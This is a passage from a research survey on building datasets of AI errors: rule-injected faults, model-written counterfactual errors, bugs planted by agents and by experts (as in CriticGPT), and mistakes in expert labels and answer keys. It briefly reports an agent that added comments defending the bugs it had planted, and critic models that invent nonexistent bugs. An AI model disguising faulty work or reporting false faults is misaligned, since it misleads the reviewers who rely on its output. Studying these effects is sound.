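share of errors that are e at c = (share of errors that occur at c) × (chance that an error at c is e)

The coverage check concerns only the second factor. It took steps where a model had failed and tested whether the rules could produce the same wrong result there. The first factor was very different between the program's errors and the models' errors, because the training program chose steps at random, while models fail at steps that are difficult for them.

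Qwen's twin solved 92% of the multiplication problems. Each solution has seven steps (four multiplications and three additions). If each failed solution contained one wrong step, about one step in 90 would be wrong, so random injection would put almost 99% of the errors on steps the model could do. A model trained on such data could learn to flag any step that differs from what it would have written. This would work well on injected errors but fail on the model's own errors, because those match what it would have written.

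Wu and colleagues do not establish the mechanism, and this explanation is incomplete. It fits the repeated mistakes but not the finding that Qwen recognized 78% of its own multiplication errors. Perhaps the twin made some errors that the trained model would not have made.

The experiment was also limited to toy tasks and models that were tiny by current standards. Wu and colleagues measured coverage only for multiplication, so the fall from 94% to 8% in Sudoku may partly reflect rules that did not match the real errors. Gemma's multiplication result is stronger evidence because the rules reproduced 99% of the mistakes there. Training on injected errors did improve Sudoku accuracy by roughly 10% for Qwen and Llama, but not for Gemma, and gains in multiplication were below 5%.

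Experiments with somewhat larger models give mixed results on whether a model's own errors work better. In *Reflective Recovery* (2026), models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to recover from their own mistakes and did better on hard reasoning problems than models trained to imitate correct answers. In a small pilot reported in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), models with 4 and 8 billion parameters were trained on verified corrections to unfinished solutions containing an error. They became better at predicting the corrections but did not reliably recover from errors more often.

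In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model likewise learned to attempt more corrections without succeeding more often. Its training examples came from another model, and the researchers were disrupting its internal activity during the test, which may have limited any improvement. Realistic errors may therefore be necessary for teaching self-correction but are not always enough.

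### Where fixed rules still help

The evidence best supports using injected errors as a first stage of training. In experiments by He and colleagues, the detector learned features from injected errors that it could not learn from a few hundred real bugs alone. But more injected data is not always better. Eslamloo and Roy cite research in which synthetic bugs chosen for their similarity to real ones worked better than a larger unfiltered set. In another setting, training first on the full synthetic set made the final detector worse.

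Rules are also more useful when they match real failures. According to *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026), earlier studies suggest that mutants are more effective the closer they are to real bugs. Stein and colleagues recommend learning the rules from a project's past bugs, which could supply method calls that general rules can't produce. Similarly, a developer could collect some of a language model's errors and write rules for the common ones. Wu and colleagues' results suggest then applying the rules where the model tends to fail, though they did not test this.

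Unrealistic errors can still expose weak tests. Software researchers have repeatedly found that tests that catch small faults also tend to catch larger ones, which they call the coupling effect. Stein and colleagues offer this as one possible reason mutation testing works even though its bugs are unlike real ones. If a detector of model errors misses simple edits, that is a clear warning, but catching them is much weaker evidence that the detector is good, as the hardware reviewers showed.

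A developer can also check whether a detector has learned to spot traces of the editing. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke trained a second detector that saw the English translations but not the Sinhala originals, so it should have been unable to tell whether a fluent translation was accurate. Given one altered and one correct translation, it still ranked the altered one as more suspicious 85% of the time, so the edits had left clues in the English. The full detector scored 97%, and its score fell to about chance when the researchers paired the translations with the wrong originals, so it did depend on the Sinhala text. They had no human labels for errors in real translations, so its precision on those is unknown.

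## Errors written by models on request

Unlike a fixed rule, which can swap a number or a comparison, a language model can misread a question or make up a plausible explanation on request. In a model-generated counterfactual, a model has rewritten a correct answer to make it wrong in a stated way, with little else changed. Each constructed error comes with its correct version, so a developer can use the two as a preference pair or as matched examples for a detector.

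The idea began around 2020, when researchers paid people to edit a text just enough to change its correct label, for example by turning a favorable film review into an unfavorable one. The researchers wanted a classifier trained on both versions to rely on the words that differed.

For the test set in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model write hallucinations instead of collecting real ones, because real ones are fairly infrequent, appear unpredictably, vary between models and are expensive to annotate. When a model plants the hallucination, the builder already knows where it is.

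### From a correct answer to a labeled pair

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, used the method to train detectors that name the type of hallucination, mark the passage and correct it. Their pipeline has four stages:

1. Choose an error type. The researchers define 11, including contradicting the input, leaving out required information and inventing a person or thing. They decide by hand which types can occur in which task.
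2. Generate. GPT-4o receives a task, its correct answer, the definition of the type and three examples. The prompt tells it to make that error in one passage, change nothing else and report which passage it changed.
3. Filter. GPT-4o checks each result against written criteria. The marked passage must contain an error, the rest must contain none, and each type adds its own conditions.
4. Verify. Two people examine a sample, which becomes the test set.

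In one example, a user asks for three types of pre-trained language-processing models (models already trained on a large body of text). The original, correct answer lists BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. The wrong answer replaces RoBERTa with TF-IDF, a formula for weighting the words in a document. The error type is "factual recall error", whose criteria require a mistake about a single fact, with no invented names and no conflict with the request. The label records the error type, the wrong passage ("TF-IDF") and the original answer as the correction.

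The GPT-4o filter passed 82.3% of the results, leaving about 90,000. People then reviewed a sample of 1,240 examples and found that only 66.4% met all the requirements. The researchers repaired about 300 of the others by hand and dropped 116. The sample seems to come from data that had already passed the filter, in which case people rejected a third of what GPT-4o had approved. That share may not hold for the whole collection, because the researchers sampled equally from each combination of task and error type. A rejected example could also contain a real error, but of the wrong type.

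Filtering made little difference to training. A detector trained on the same amount of unfiltered data scored 75.7 at naming the error type, compared with 76.3 with filtering. Scores are F1 averaged over the error types, on a scale from 0 to 100. This fits the earlier finding that some wrong labels in training do little harm to detectors.

### What the request leaves out

A model asked to write an error starts from the correct answer and changes it deliberately. When a model states a falsehood in ordinary use, it often has the fact wrong. The generator is therefore least likely to write, as errors, the falsehoods it would give as its own best answers. Filtering with the same model doesn't help, and filtering with a different one helps only where the two don't make the same mistakes.

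Generators also tend to produce errors they can easily name. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), a test of how well models repair programs, uses several language models to plant the bugs. Without a list of bug types, a generator tends to converge on one family, usually faulty checks such as an off-by-one limit. The benchmark therefore gives the generators a list of 23 types. Ten resemble the default rules of two common mutation tools, and the other 13, which include calls to functions that a newer version of a library has removed, have no counterpart in those rules. In an early pilot with edits like those the mutation tools make, leading models repaired at least 90% of the programs, so the pilot could show little difference between them.

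A list of error types covers only the errors on it. One way to choose the types is to measure what models get wrong. Qiu and colleagues checked which kinds of names, numbers and dates appeared most often in false statements by language models. Rates were especially high for numbers and dates, and also high for people and works. The researchers then chose three kinds of error to plant: attaching a fact to the wrong person or place, altering a number, and inventing a detail. This makes the kinds realistic but not their proportions. For example, the researchers chose to include obvious, moderate and subtle errors in roughly equal numbers, and the test set's English transcripts of models using tools contain 2,206, 2,286 and 2,251 of them respectively.

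The wording of a planted error can reveal it. In *BuggyMLE* (Wu, Qiang and colleagues, 2026), an agent planted bugs in machine-learning code and often added comments defending the faulty lines. A detector trained on such code could learn to treat comments that justify a choice as signs of a bug. Such cues may partly explain why Chen and colleagues' fine-tuned detector did much worse on unprompted errors than on planted ones.

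Finally, the rewritten answer may not be wrong. In another example from Xu and colleagues, the task is to retell from another character's point of view a sentence about Sophie, who was exhausted after a long day at school. Their detector marks "Tom found Sophie exhausted" as an omission because it leaves out the school day, but many readers would accept it.

### Bugs made by accident

In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) compared deliberate errors with accidental ones. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, working as a coding agent, access to 128 software projects. In one condition they told it to insert a subtle bug that would break an existing test. In the other they told it to add a new feature without breaking what already worked, and collected the cases where it broke a test anyway.

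Qwen3-32B was trained to repair software, first on about 5,600 successful repairs by Claude and then on about 1,200 more for one further kind of bug. It was tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects.

| Bugs in the second stage | Problems solved, average of three runs | Problems solved in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| No second stage | 49.9% | 37.0% |
| Inserted on purpose by an agent | 49.9% | 33.0% |
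| Made by rules or by models rewriting code | 50.5% | 36.6% |
| Restored by undoing programmers' edits | 50.7% | 36.6% |
| Made by accident while adding features | 51.9% | 39.4% |

With the same number of examples, training on accidental bugs gave the best results, while training on bugs inserted on purpose brought no average gain. But training on accidental bugs solved about 10 more problems out of 500 than skipping the second stage, and this lead disappeared with a smaller model. Qwen3-14B solved 41.1% after the first stage and 40.4% after the same kind of training on accidental bugs, although reinforcement learning on those bugs raised its score to 42.2%.

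The purposeful and accidental bugs also differed in type and size. When a language model sorted them by type, most of the purposeful ones involved outdated stored information or data that two parts of a program shared by mistake. The prompt had suggested such bugs by requesting ones that a programmer could find only by running the code, so a broader request might have produced a broader mix. The accidental bugs were spread more evenly across types and were closer to the mix in real projects, but they were much larger changes. They touched 4.2 files on average, compared with 1.3 for purposeful bugs and 1.2 for SWE-bench Verified, partly because each change included the whole new feature.

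Such an accident counts as a found error if the agent tried to keep everything working and broke something anyway, since it made the bug on an ordinary task. Keeping only the runs that broke a test selects among these errors but doesn't change how they arose. But the pipeline diagram also shows that if the tests still pass, the agent is asked to keep changing the code until they fail. These bugs are at least provoked, and they are constructed if the agent knows that a failing test is the goal. In either case, a failing test is an imperfect label, because a new feature may rightly change the behavior that an old test checks.

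Claude also made the accidental errors, while the model being trained was Qwen. Sonwane and colleagues suggest having the model in training add the features itself, which would supply on-policy errors. They also expect the current method to become less effective if the stronger model stops making such errors.

### Catching reviewers' real mistakes

Bugs inserted on purpose barely helped Qwen3-32B, but planted errors have worked better elsewhere. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trained detectors to find false claims in peer reviews of scientific papers, such as a complaint that a paper lacks a comparison it contains. The data started as human-written reviews for two machine-learning conferences. Language models built a tree of error types from nine broad headings, and experts merged overlapping types. A model then rewrote individual sentences in the reviews, using only error types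 that suited each sentence. For instance, it could alter a number in a sentence about results, but not in one about clarity.

The final filter was weak because it discarded a rewritten sentence only if the sentence still meant the same as the original. A sentence with a different meaning could pass even if it was still true of the paper.

The fine-tuned detector, based on Qwen3-32B, nevertheless reached an F1 of 0.91 at spotting planted sentences, compared with 0.71 for GPT-5.2 without such training. The test on errors that nobody had planted used 1,161 real reviews, in which annotators identified 20 false claims. A detector trained only on planted errors from the other conference caught all 20, with a false-alarm rate of 22.1%.

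If each of the 20 known errors was in a different review, the detector also flagged about 252 of the 1,141 sound reviews, and only 7% of its flags were correct. An editor could not act on these flags without checking them. But a developer looking for labeled errors could read 272 flagged reviews instead of all 1,161 and still find all 20 known errors. The detector's true recall may be below 100%, because a detector that catches 86% of such errors would still catch all 20 about 5% of the time, and nobody can count the false claims that the annotators overlooked.

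Lin and colleagues also tested whether the detector had learned the style of one generator by training it on errors written by Qwen3-32B and testing it on errors written by Mistral-Small-3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. Detection F1 changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average, which largely rules out quirks of Qwen as the explanation. The detector could still be picking up traces that all three models leave, since in each case a machine had inserted a sentence into a review by a person. The 20 real mistakes are better evidence against that possibility.

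The detectors from Xu and colleagues transferred less well. On their own test of planted hallucinations, the 14-billion-parameter version was right 89.1% of the time and GPT-4o 63.1%. On real answers that models had given to general requests, the detector raised more false alarms and scored 79.9%, slightly behind GPT-4o at 81.3%. On FaithBench, a set of difficult summaries written by recent models, the best version scored 57.7%, where guessing would score 50%, but no other detector tested did better. Qiu and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuned models learned to recognize particular patterns of hallucination but did not generalize reliably to other data.

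False alarms are a problem in both projects, partly because of the training data. A planted error stands out because the rest of the answer is correct and often simple, but real text contains many passages that are odd, exaggerated or incomplete without being wrong. When Lin and colleagues inspected 200 flags by hand, they found false alarms where a reviewer had only quoted an inflated claim from the paper. A detector needs training examples of such passages marked as acceptable to learn not to flag them.

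### Natural-looking errors in unnatural proportions

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* tests whether planted bugs look natural. Programmers with over five years of Python experience read 200 faulty programs in random order. Half came from the benchmark and half from an earlier collection called DebugBench, matched by number of bugs and kind of problem. For each program, the programmers guessed whether the bug was natural or planted by a language model. They were right 55% of the time, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so they did not reliably beat guessing.

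The comparison is weaker than it looks because the paper treats the DebugBench programs as natural in this test but elsewhere describes DebugBench as synthetic. If people or models had planted those bugs too, the programmers were trying to tell one set of planted bugs from another. A better test would use bugs that a model made by accident while writing code.

Even a perfect result in that test would not show whether the bugs occur in the right proportions. In the invented figures below, every planted bug exactly copies a bug the model really makes.

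| Kind of bug | Share of real bugs | Share of planted bugs | Caught by a detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread task | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Wrong library call | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| Off-by-one limit | 10% | 60% | 90% |

The detector's recall is 78% on the planted bugs and 48% on the real ones. An expert reading one program at a time would find every planted bug plausible. The programmers in the experiment didn't know how common each type of error was in the two sets. Someone who did could do better by calling every off-by-one error planted and every misread task real, which would be right 75% of the time on an even mixture.

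Proportions can also be wrong within a type of error. A generator may put its off-by-one errors in easy functions, while the model makes its own in difficult ones. The difficulty of the bugs varies with the generator. Models fixed an average of 83.1% of the bugs written by GPT-5.1-Codex but only 67.6% of those written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, although both generators worked from the same list and passed the same checks. A detector could therefore score noticeably differently depending on which generator wrote the test bugs.

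### Wrong steps that a logic checker confirms

*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* uses a rule to create an error and a language model to put it into words, which removes most of the doubt about whether the planted error is actually wrong.

A program first builds a correct chain of reasoning from formal rules, and a logic checker confirms that each step follows. The program then corrupts one step. For most types of error, the checker rejects the example if the new conclusion could still follow from the earlier steps. For errors in the structure of the argument, it checks instead that the step breaks the required order or direction. The program recomputes everything after the corrupted step as if that step were true, so the later steps are consistent with it. Finally, a model writes both the correct and corrupted chains in ordinary language, using the same names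 and background.

In one story, a person named London either grew up by the coast or learned to navigate by sound, but not both. London did not grow up by the coast. The correct chain ends with the conclusion that London learned to navigate by sound, and the corrupted one ends with the opposite conclusion.

The 20,000 training examples contain 11 types of error.

| Error | Share |
|---|---|
| Reads "exactly one of the two" as "both or neither" | 18.1% |
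| Reads "exactly one of the two" as "at least one" | 18.0% |
| Confuses "and" with "or" | 18.0% |
| Ignores a required condition | 9.7% |
| Accepts the "if" part of a rule and denies the "then" part | 7.3% |
| Uses an "if-then" rule backwards | 6.5% |
| Repeats a step already established | 5.9% |
| Argues in a circle | 4.7% |
| Judges a compound statement by one of its parts | 4.6% |
| Uses a fact before establishing it | 4.3% |
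| Changes a fact using a rule that does not apply | 2.9% |

Even after the builders rebalanced the data, the three most common error types make up 54% of it. Mistakes about "exactly one of the two" are common here because the formal rules often use that relation, which is rare in most mathematical solutions. The checker also can't determine what should count as an error. A repeated step is logically sound, and the rules of *AudioProcessBench* would probably allow it.

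Detectors trained on these examples got better at finding real model errors, but from a very low level. On ProcessBench, Llama-3.1-8B had an F1 of 4.1 out of 100 before training, 10.0 after 5,000 examples and 19.2 after 20,000. The detector that Alibaba's team trained on human labels scored 56.5, though its base model was different and its training data was mathematics. The labels on the requested errors were almost certainly right, but that evidently didn't make up for the errors being of the wrong kinds.

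The trained models were also better at choosing among eight attempted answers to logic questions. The average score on seven test sets rose from 0.528 to 0.591 for Llama and from 0.567 to 0.615 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Training may not have been necessary for this improvement. With Llama, taking the most common answer gives scores that average 0.609 over the seven sets, although the paper's summary gives that average as 0.574.

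### Good and bad bugs from one generator

In *BuggyMLE*, an agent with no list of error types explored a machine-learning project and planted bugs wherever they fitted, from data loading to evaluation. A set of changes counted only if it crashed the program or lowered its score by clearly more than the normal variation between runs. A rejected attempt went back to the agent with an explanation, up to five times.

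A change that lowers the score may still contain edits that do nothing. To find them, the researchers undid edits until the original score returned, then applied each edit alone to the clean project. They labeled the harmless ones decoys and left them out of the grading. Few methods for prose can test so directly which part of an answer is wrong.

The surviving bugs varied widely in quality, from obvious sabotage to subtle flaws in the design of a model. A language model rated nearly half of them 4 or 5 out of 5 for realism. A human expert reviewed 30 of them and found 27 plausible in real production code. The two results are compatible, since a bug can be plausible without closely resembling the mistakes engineers usually make.

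The bugs with high ratings were also the hardest to repair, for every model tested. Many were poor choices rather than plain mistakes, such as discarding too many of the examples that teach a model what not to flag. Filtering for realism will therefore produce a harder test from the same generator, while a test set that keeps the clumsy bugs will overestimate how well models handle realistic ones.

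Training on planted errors helped Qwen3.5-9B fix real ones, but only when the projects varied suitably in difficulty and training included reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted the repairs itself. Wu, Qiang and colleagues trained the model on projects with few, moderate and many planted changes, using reinforcement learning after an initial stage of imitation. Its success rate on SWE-bench Lite, which consists of real software problems, rose from 24.3% to 33.0%. The rate fell to 17.0% with only easy projects, 22.0% with only hard ones, and 18.3% with imitation alone.

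## Paid experts who find, judge or plant errors

Developers pay experts to do three jobs. Some read a model's output and mark its errors. Others judge errors that an annotator or a model has already flagged, which adds no new text but can change the labels. Others plant mistakes in good answers, as the models in the previous section did. Confirming a mistake that someone has pointed out is usually easier than noticing it unaided, so the same person may be reliable at one job and poor at another.

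### Marking errors in model output

In 2023, OpenAI researchers released PRM800K, an early large collection of expert labels. It contains 800,000 human judgments of whether individual steps in a model's solutions to competition mathematics problems are right. Recchia and colleagues recount that a system trained on these labels solved 78% of the test problems, far more than one trained only on whether final answers were right. However, mistakes in mathematics are relatively unambiguous, and people may agree less about other kinds of output.

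Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, built a dataset called ReaLMistake from tasks on which they expected annotators to agree. The tasks were to write a math word problem to a specification, check a claim against evidence, or decide whether a question contained a factual mistake. Fourteen faculty members and graduate students labeled 900 answers from GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. For each answer, one annotator recorded whether it contained an error, what type it was and why, and another verified the record.

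To measure agreement, Kamoi and colleagues had three experts label 35 answers for each combination of task and model. Their average F1 was 95.7 out of 100, with 92.0 on GPT-4's answers and 99.4 on Llama's. Part of that gap exists because Llama made more errors, which raises F1 even for someone who guesses, but a stronger model's errors may also be harder to label. The high agreement came with narrower coverage. The researchers left out tasks that required specialist knowledge or very long documents because annotators would have found them too difficult.

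Recchia and colleagues instead sought out specialists. For the model-written arguments in *FindTheFlaws*, the specialists marked every sentence that seemed illogical, untrue, misleading or otherwise seriously flawed. They nearly always worked independently.

| Subject | Experts | Sentences | Only one objected | At least two objected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract law | Three US attorneys | 268 | 17% | 39% |
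| Evidence law | Three US attorneys | 254 | 23% | 36% |
| Lojban | Two experienced speakers | 1,938 | 16% | 57% |
| Surgery | A surgical resident and a general practitioner | 2,383 | 20% | 25% |

The surgical arguments contain 598 errors if both doctors must object and 1,077 if one objection is enough. Recchia and colleagues counted only the sentences on which both doctors agreed, and excluded the disputed ones when they tested models.

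### Why OpenAI paid people to plant bugs

In 2024, OpenAI trained a critic, a model that reads an answer and comments on its faults. The usual method would have been to show people several critiques of an ordinary answer and train the critic toward the ones they preferred. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes several problems with this method. People might prefer a critique for its style, be unable to check an obscure claim, or fail to notice a fault that every critique had missed. Many answers would also contain no serious fault. Planting a bug in the answer solves much of this, because the person comparing the critiques then knows at least one thing a good critique should mention.

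The contractors came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT and reported a median of five years' experience with the programming language Python. They worked as follows:

1. The contractor edits code that ChatGPT has written to add a subtle bug, then describes the bug as if they had caught it while reviewing the code.
2. The contractor asks an existing critic model for three critiques and checks that at least one of them misses the bug.
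3. The contractor ranks four critiques of the edited code, three from models and one made from the contractor's own description.

OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings and used it to train the new critic, called CriticGPT.

The check in step 2 mainly removes bugs that are very easy to catch. If a critic catches a bug with probability q on each attempt, the bug passes with probability 1 − q³. A bug that the critic catches half the time passes in 87.5% of cases, and one that it catches 90% of the time still passes in 27%. OpenAI did not strictly enforce the rule, but the check made the bugs noticeably harder for both the researchers and the critics to find. It also updated the critic twice during the project, so some later bugs had to get past an early version of CriticGPT.

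### Planted bugs and bugs that people had caught

For comparison, McAleese and colleagues collected natural bugs from ordinary ChatGPT training, choosing answers that a contractor had rated poorly with a clear explanation of the fault. These bugs were easier to catch and less severe than the planted ones, partly because the sample included only bugs a person had already noticed. Neither set includes bugs that a model writes by itself and people overlook.

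Although the planted bugs were unrepresentative, training on them produced better critics. Critics trained only on unmodified answers did much worse in automated tests, on both planted and natural bugs. The contractors had also agreed less often about which critique of an unmodified answer was better, and McAleese and colleagues suspect that this disagreement produced a worse reward model. If they are right, planting bugs helped because it made the critiques easier to judge.

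Still, the planted bugs were unrepresentative. One version of CriticGPT learned not to mention kinds of error that were rare among them, so its advantage over ChatGPT was larger on planted bugs than on natural ones. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on natural bugs and in more than 80% on planted bugs, so a developer who tested only on planted bugs would have overestimated the critic's advantage.

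OpenAI also looked for errors that people had missed. It ran CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT training answers, mostly unrelated to code, that one contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem in an answer, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique at hand. In 24% of these reviews, the contractor confirmed a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When other contractors reread "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

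The two figures have different denominators. The 24% covers only answers to which CriticGPT objected, so it is not the error rate for all the "flawless" data. Reviewers found errors in those answers about four times as often as when they reread answers without CriticGPT's help. Some of the objections may have been wrong but persuaded reviewers anyway, since CriticGPT invented more bugs than people did. Contractors who started from its comments wrote more complete critiques than contractors working alone, and invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT alone.

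McAleese and colleagues suggested having models plant the bugs so that they would be closer to natural errors, and several projects in the previous section have since done so. Recchia and colleagues extended the planting of errors by experts to biology, chemistry and physics. GPT-4 drafted wrong solutions to 198 graduate-level questions. Twenty experts, 17 of them with doctorates, then tried to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert with a search engine. They revised 165 drafts and accepted the other 33.

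In 19 cases the experts or researchers changed the answer options, most often because the experts could not argue convincingly for any of the wrong ones. The collection therefore favors errors that someone can defend. The experts also tried to give each flawed solution one clear first error, but a model shown both the correct and the flawed solution identified the recorded first error on only 74% of 191 questions.

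### What experts miss

Experts often lack the specific knowledge needed to recognize an error. OpenAI's contractors knew Python but sometimes didn't know the library that a program used. Recchia and colleagues had to reassign science questions when experts said a question was outside their field. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 research problems in theoretical physics, and they doubt that any one physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. A developer who hires a physicist to mark answers to such problems will get labels only for the errors that physicist can recognize.

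Even the right expert can miss errors without enough time to check an answer. The annotators for Kamoi and colleagues averaged six minutes per answer, while a typical problem from Chandra and colleagues would take a world expert about a day or less. In six minutes, an annotator could notice a wrong sign in a solution to such a problem but could not redo the calculation.

In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) studied what a first reading misses. They collected chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases, and divided each answer into an average of eight sections. Medical professionals, medical students and AI researchers read the answers first, and GPT-5 searched them separately. Cecil and Freedman then sent 834 sections to medical experts and to fact-checkers. The first readers had disagreed with each other or with GPT-5 on nearly all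 of these sections.

The medical experts judged that 703 of the 834 sections contained an error. A typical first reader had flagged 17% of those, and GPT-5 had flagged 75%. Of the sections that the fact-checkers judged to contain an error, a typical first reader had flagged 16% and GPT-5 had flagged 82%. The comparison is biased toward GPT-5, because 389 of the sections were in the pool only on the basis of its flags, and the adjudicators (who made the later judgments) read its comments. Even so, readers caught some of the confirmed errors that GPT-5 missed. Errors that neither the readers nor GPT-5 flagged are mostly absent from the pool.

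Readers may also check an explanation less carefully when its conclusion is correct. Recchia and colleagues had programmers look for faults in explanations of whether a program worked. A single programmer's account of the fault matched the reference account 60% of the time when the explanation's verdict was wrong, but 26% of the time when the verdict was right and the reasoning was faulty.

Experts sometimes find a model's error more convincing than the correct answer. In the medical part of *FindTheFlaws*, clinicians could search the internet while reviewing GPT-4's answers, 80% of which were wrong according to the answer key. On the first 149 questions, one clinician agreed with GPT-4 69% of the time and with the key only 46%. The researchers then told the clinicians that the model did poorly on such questions. On the remaining 170, this clinician agreed with GPT-4 and with the key about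 58% of the time each. Agreement rates for the other clinicians, who shared the second set of reviews, hardly changed.

In a test on 222 of the questions, a single clinician recognized 92% of the sound answers but only 44% of the flawed ones. The true figure for flawed answers may be lower, because the researchers had excluded 97 questions on which neither clinician chose the answer in the key. But some of those keys may have been wrong, or may have reflected American practice while the clinicians had trained in Britain.

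OpenAI found a similar limit with competition programming. Researchers sampled many ChatGPT solutions to each hard problem, picked one that passed the tests and one that failed, and gave contractors 20 minutes to say which was correct without running the code. The contractors were less accurate on harder problems, and critiques from an early critic model did not help them significantly. A developer who trains a model on such judgments rewards it for errors that people can't see.

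### Correct answers marked wrong

An expert can also label a correct answer as an error. This mistake is hard to catch because the expert's judgment is usually the standard. If a developer trains a model on that label, the model learns to avoid the correct answer.

Chandra and colleagues at first thought that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had made mistakes on several of their 50 problems. When they consulted the physicists who had written the problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' own solutions. After the physicists corrected their solutions, the model's answers proved right in all of these cases, giving it 49 correct answers out of 50. The remaining failure is debatable because the intended solution uses some of the question's terms loosely. A set of model errors labeled from the first grading would have consisted mostly of correct answers.

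The problem grows as models improve. Let e be the share of a model's answers that are really wrong and k the chance that the answer key is wrong. If a wrong answer never happens to match a wrong key, then

share of "wrong" marks that are false = k(1 − e) / [e + k(1 − e)]

With a key that is wrong 5% of the time, the result depends heavily on the model.

| Answers really wrong | Answers marked wrong | Share of those marks that are false |
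|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.5% | 5% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 31% |
| 2% | 6.9% | 71% |

A key that was good enough for collecting a weak model's errors can therefore be useless for a strong one.

Answer keys for difficult questions may be wrong more than 5% of the time. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions. In 16 of them, the official answer was wrong or physically impossible. The main study kept 79 questions, corrected the official answers to 14 of them, and had three models answer each one. By the corrected key, 154 of the 237 solutions (65%) reached the right answer and 83 did not. If the models did equally well on the 14 corrected questions, the original key would have marked about 27 correct answers wrong, which is about a quarter of all the answers it would have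 marked wrong.

Audits can correct such labels, but rechecking every one is expensive. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, used models to choose which labels to recheck. Their benchmark has 4,917 items, each asking which dictionary meaning a word has in a given sentence, and a linguist had already corrected it once. Eight versions of GPT-5.5 answered every item. The researchers then sent three professional lexicographers the 363 items on which at least six versions gave answers that differed from the existing label.

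The lexicographers worked separately and did not see the existing labels. When at least two chose the same meaning, it became the label. This changed 211 labels, confirmed 96 and removed 56 items that had no majority or that at least two lexicographers could not answer. In "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth", for example, the old label for "study" was the activity of investigating, but all three lexicographers thought it meant the written report.

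These counts don't give the benchmark's error rate, because they cover only items that the models flagged as suspicious. The method also can't find a mistake that the models share with the original annotator. As Philippov and colleagues point out, every correction moved a label toward a meaning that at least one model preferred. The same bias would affect a physics answer key if experts rechecked it only where a model disagreed.

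Similar searches have found faults elsewhere. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reviewed questions where at most one model's answer matched the key, and found that the key was wrong for two of the 25 multiple-choice questions on one statistics exam. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), an expert used statistical warning signs to find 16 invalid questions that earlier revisions had missed. Several question writers for *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) found mistakes in their own answers without the help of a model, when the organizers required them to write out a solution.

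A representative sample avoids the bias toward models but yields fewer corrections. For *HEART-Bench* (2026), a test about how fictional characters would act, three experts answered 176 sampled questions without seeing the answer key. All three chose the keyed answer on 89% of the questions. On each of the other 19, two of the three chose it, and a fourth expert who reviewed those questions upheld the key every time.

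Reviewers can miss bad labels too, and a developer can measure how often by mixing in labels already known to be right or wrong. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), an annotator who checked image labels accepted all of the correct controls but caught only 10 of the 14 wrong ones. If the same annotator found 10% of a benchmark's labels wrong, the corrected estimate would be 10% divided by 10/14, or 14%. That adjustment is very rough because there were only 14 wrong controls.

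### Whether a disputed output is an error

How to treat a disagreement between experts about an output depends on its cause. Some experts may have missed a fault that they would recognize if they were shown it. They may all see the same feature but apply different standards, or the question may have no single right answer.

Majority voting works badly when experts overlook errors. Suppose three readers each notice a certain kind of error 30% of the time, independently, and never object to a sound passage. At least two of them will flag the error in 22% of cases, and at least one will in 66%, so the vote would discard two-thirds of the errors that someone had found. Cecil and Freedman's results suggest that majority voting does discard real errors in practice, since later reviewers confirmed most of the errors in disputed sections.

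Adjudication, in which another expert reviews the disputed cases, can recover these errors, but adjudicators also disagree. When Cecil and Freedman gave 114 sections to two medical experts each, the pairs agreed on 81% of them. The experts answered "error" about 89% of the time, and two people answering at random at that rate would agree on about 80% of sections (0.89² + 0.11²). The fact-checkers agreed on 67% of 203 sections, against about 62% expected by chance. A second adjudicator might well have labeled an individual section differently.

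In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six physicists independently marked 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% of the time on whether the solution contained any error. They agreed only 43% of the time on which step contained the first error, or 64% if adjacent steps counted as a match. A developer can therefore trust a label on the whole solution more than a label on a step, even when both come from the same person.

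For the main study, physicists labeled 174 of the 237 solutions, and two language models debated all 237. The lead author settled the differences without seeing which labels came from people and which from models, which prevented a preference for either side. But many of the hardest labels still depended on this one person, whose ruling determined the labels for 16 of the 24 solutions that reached a correct answer through a faulty step.

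When experts disagree because they apply different standards, another expert's opinion cannot settle the matter. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examines 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether chatbot responses met particular criteria, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The judgments come from the HealthBench test, whose creators attribute the disagreement to differing views of what makes a good response.

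Labels for offensive text show the same problem more clearly, although the text comes from people rather than models. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines posts that some annotators called hateful and others merely offensive. In 73% of the pairs who chose different labels, the two annotators had highlighted largely the same words but differed on whether they made the post hateful.

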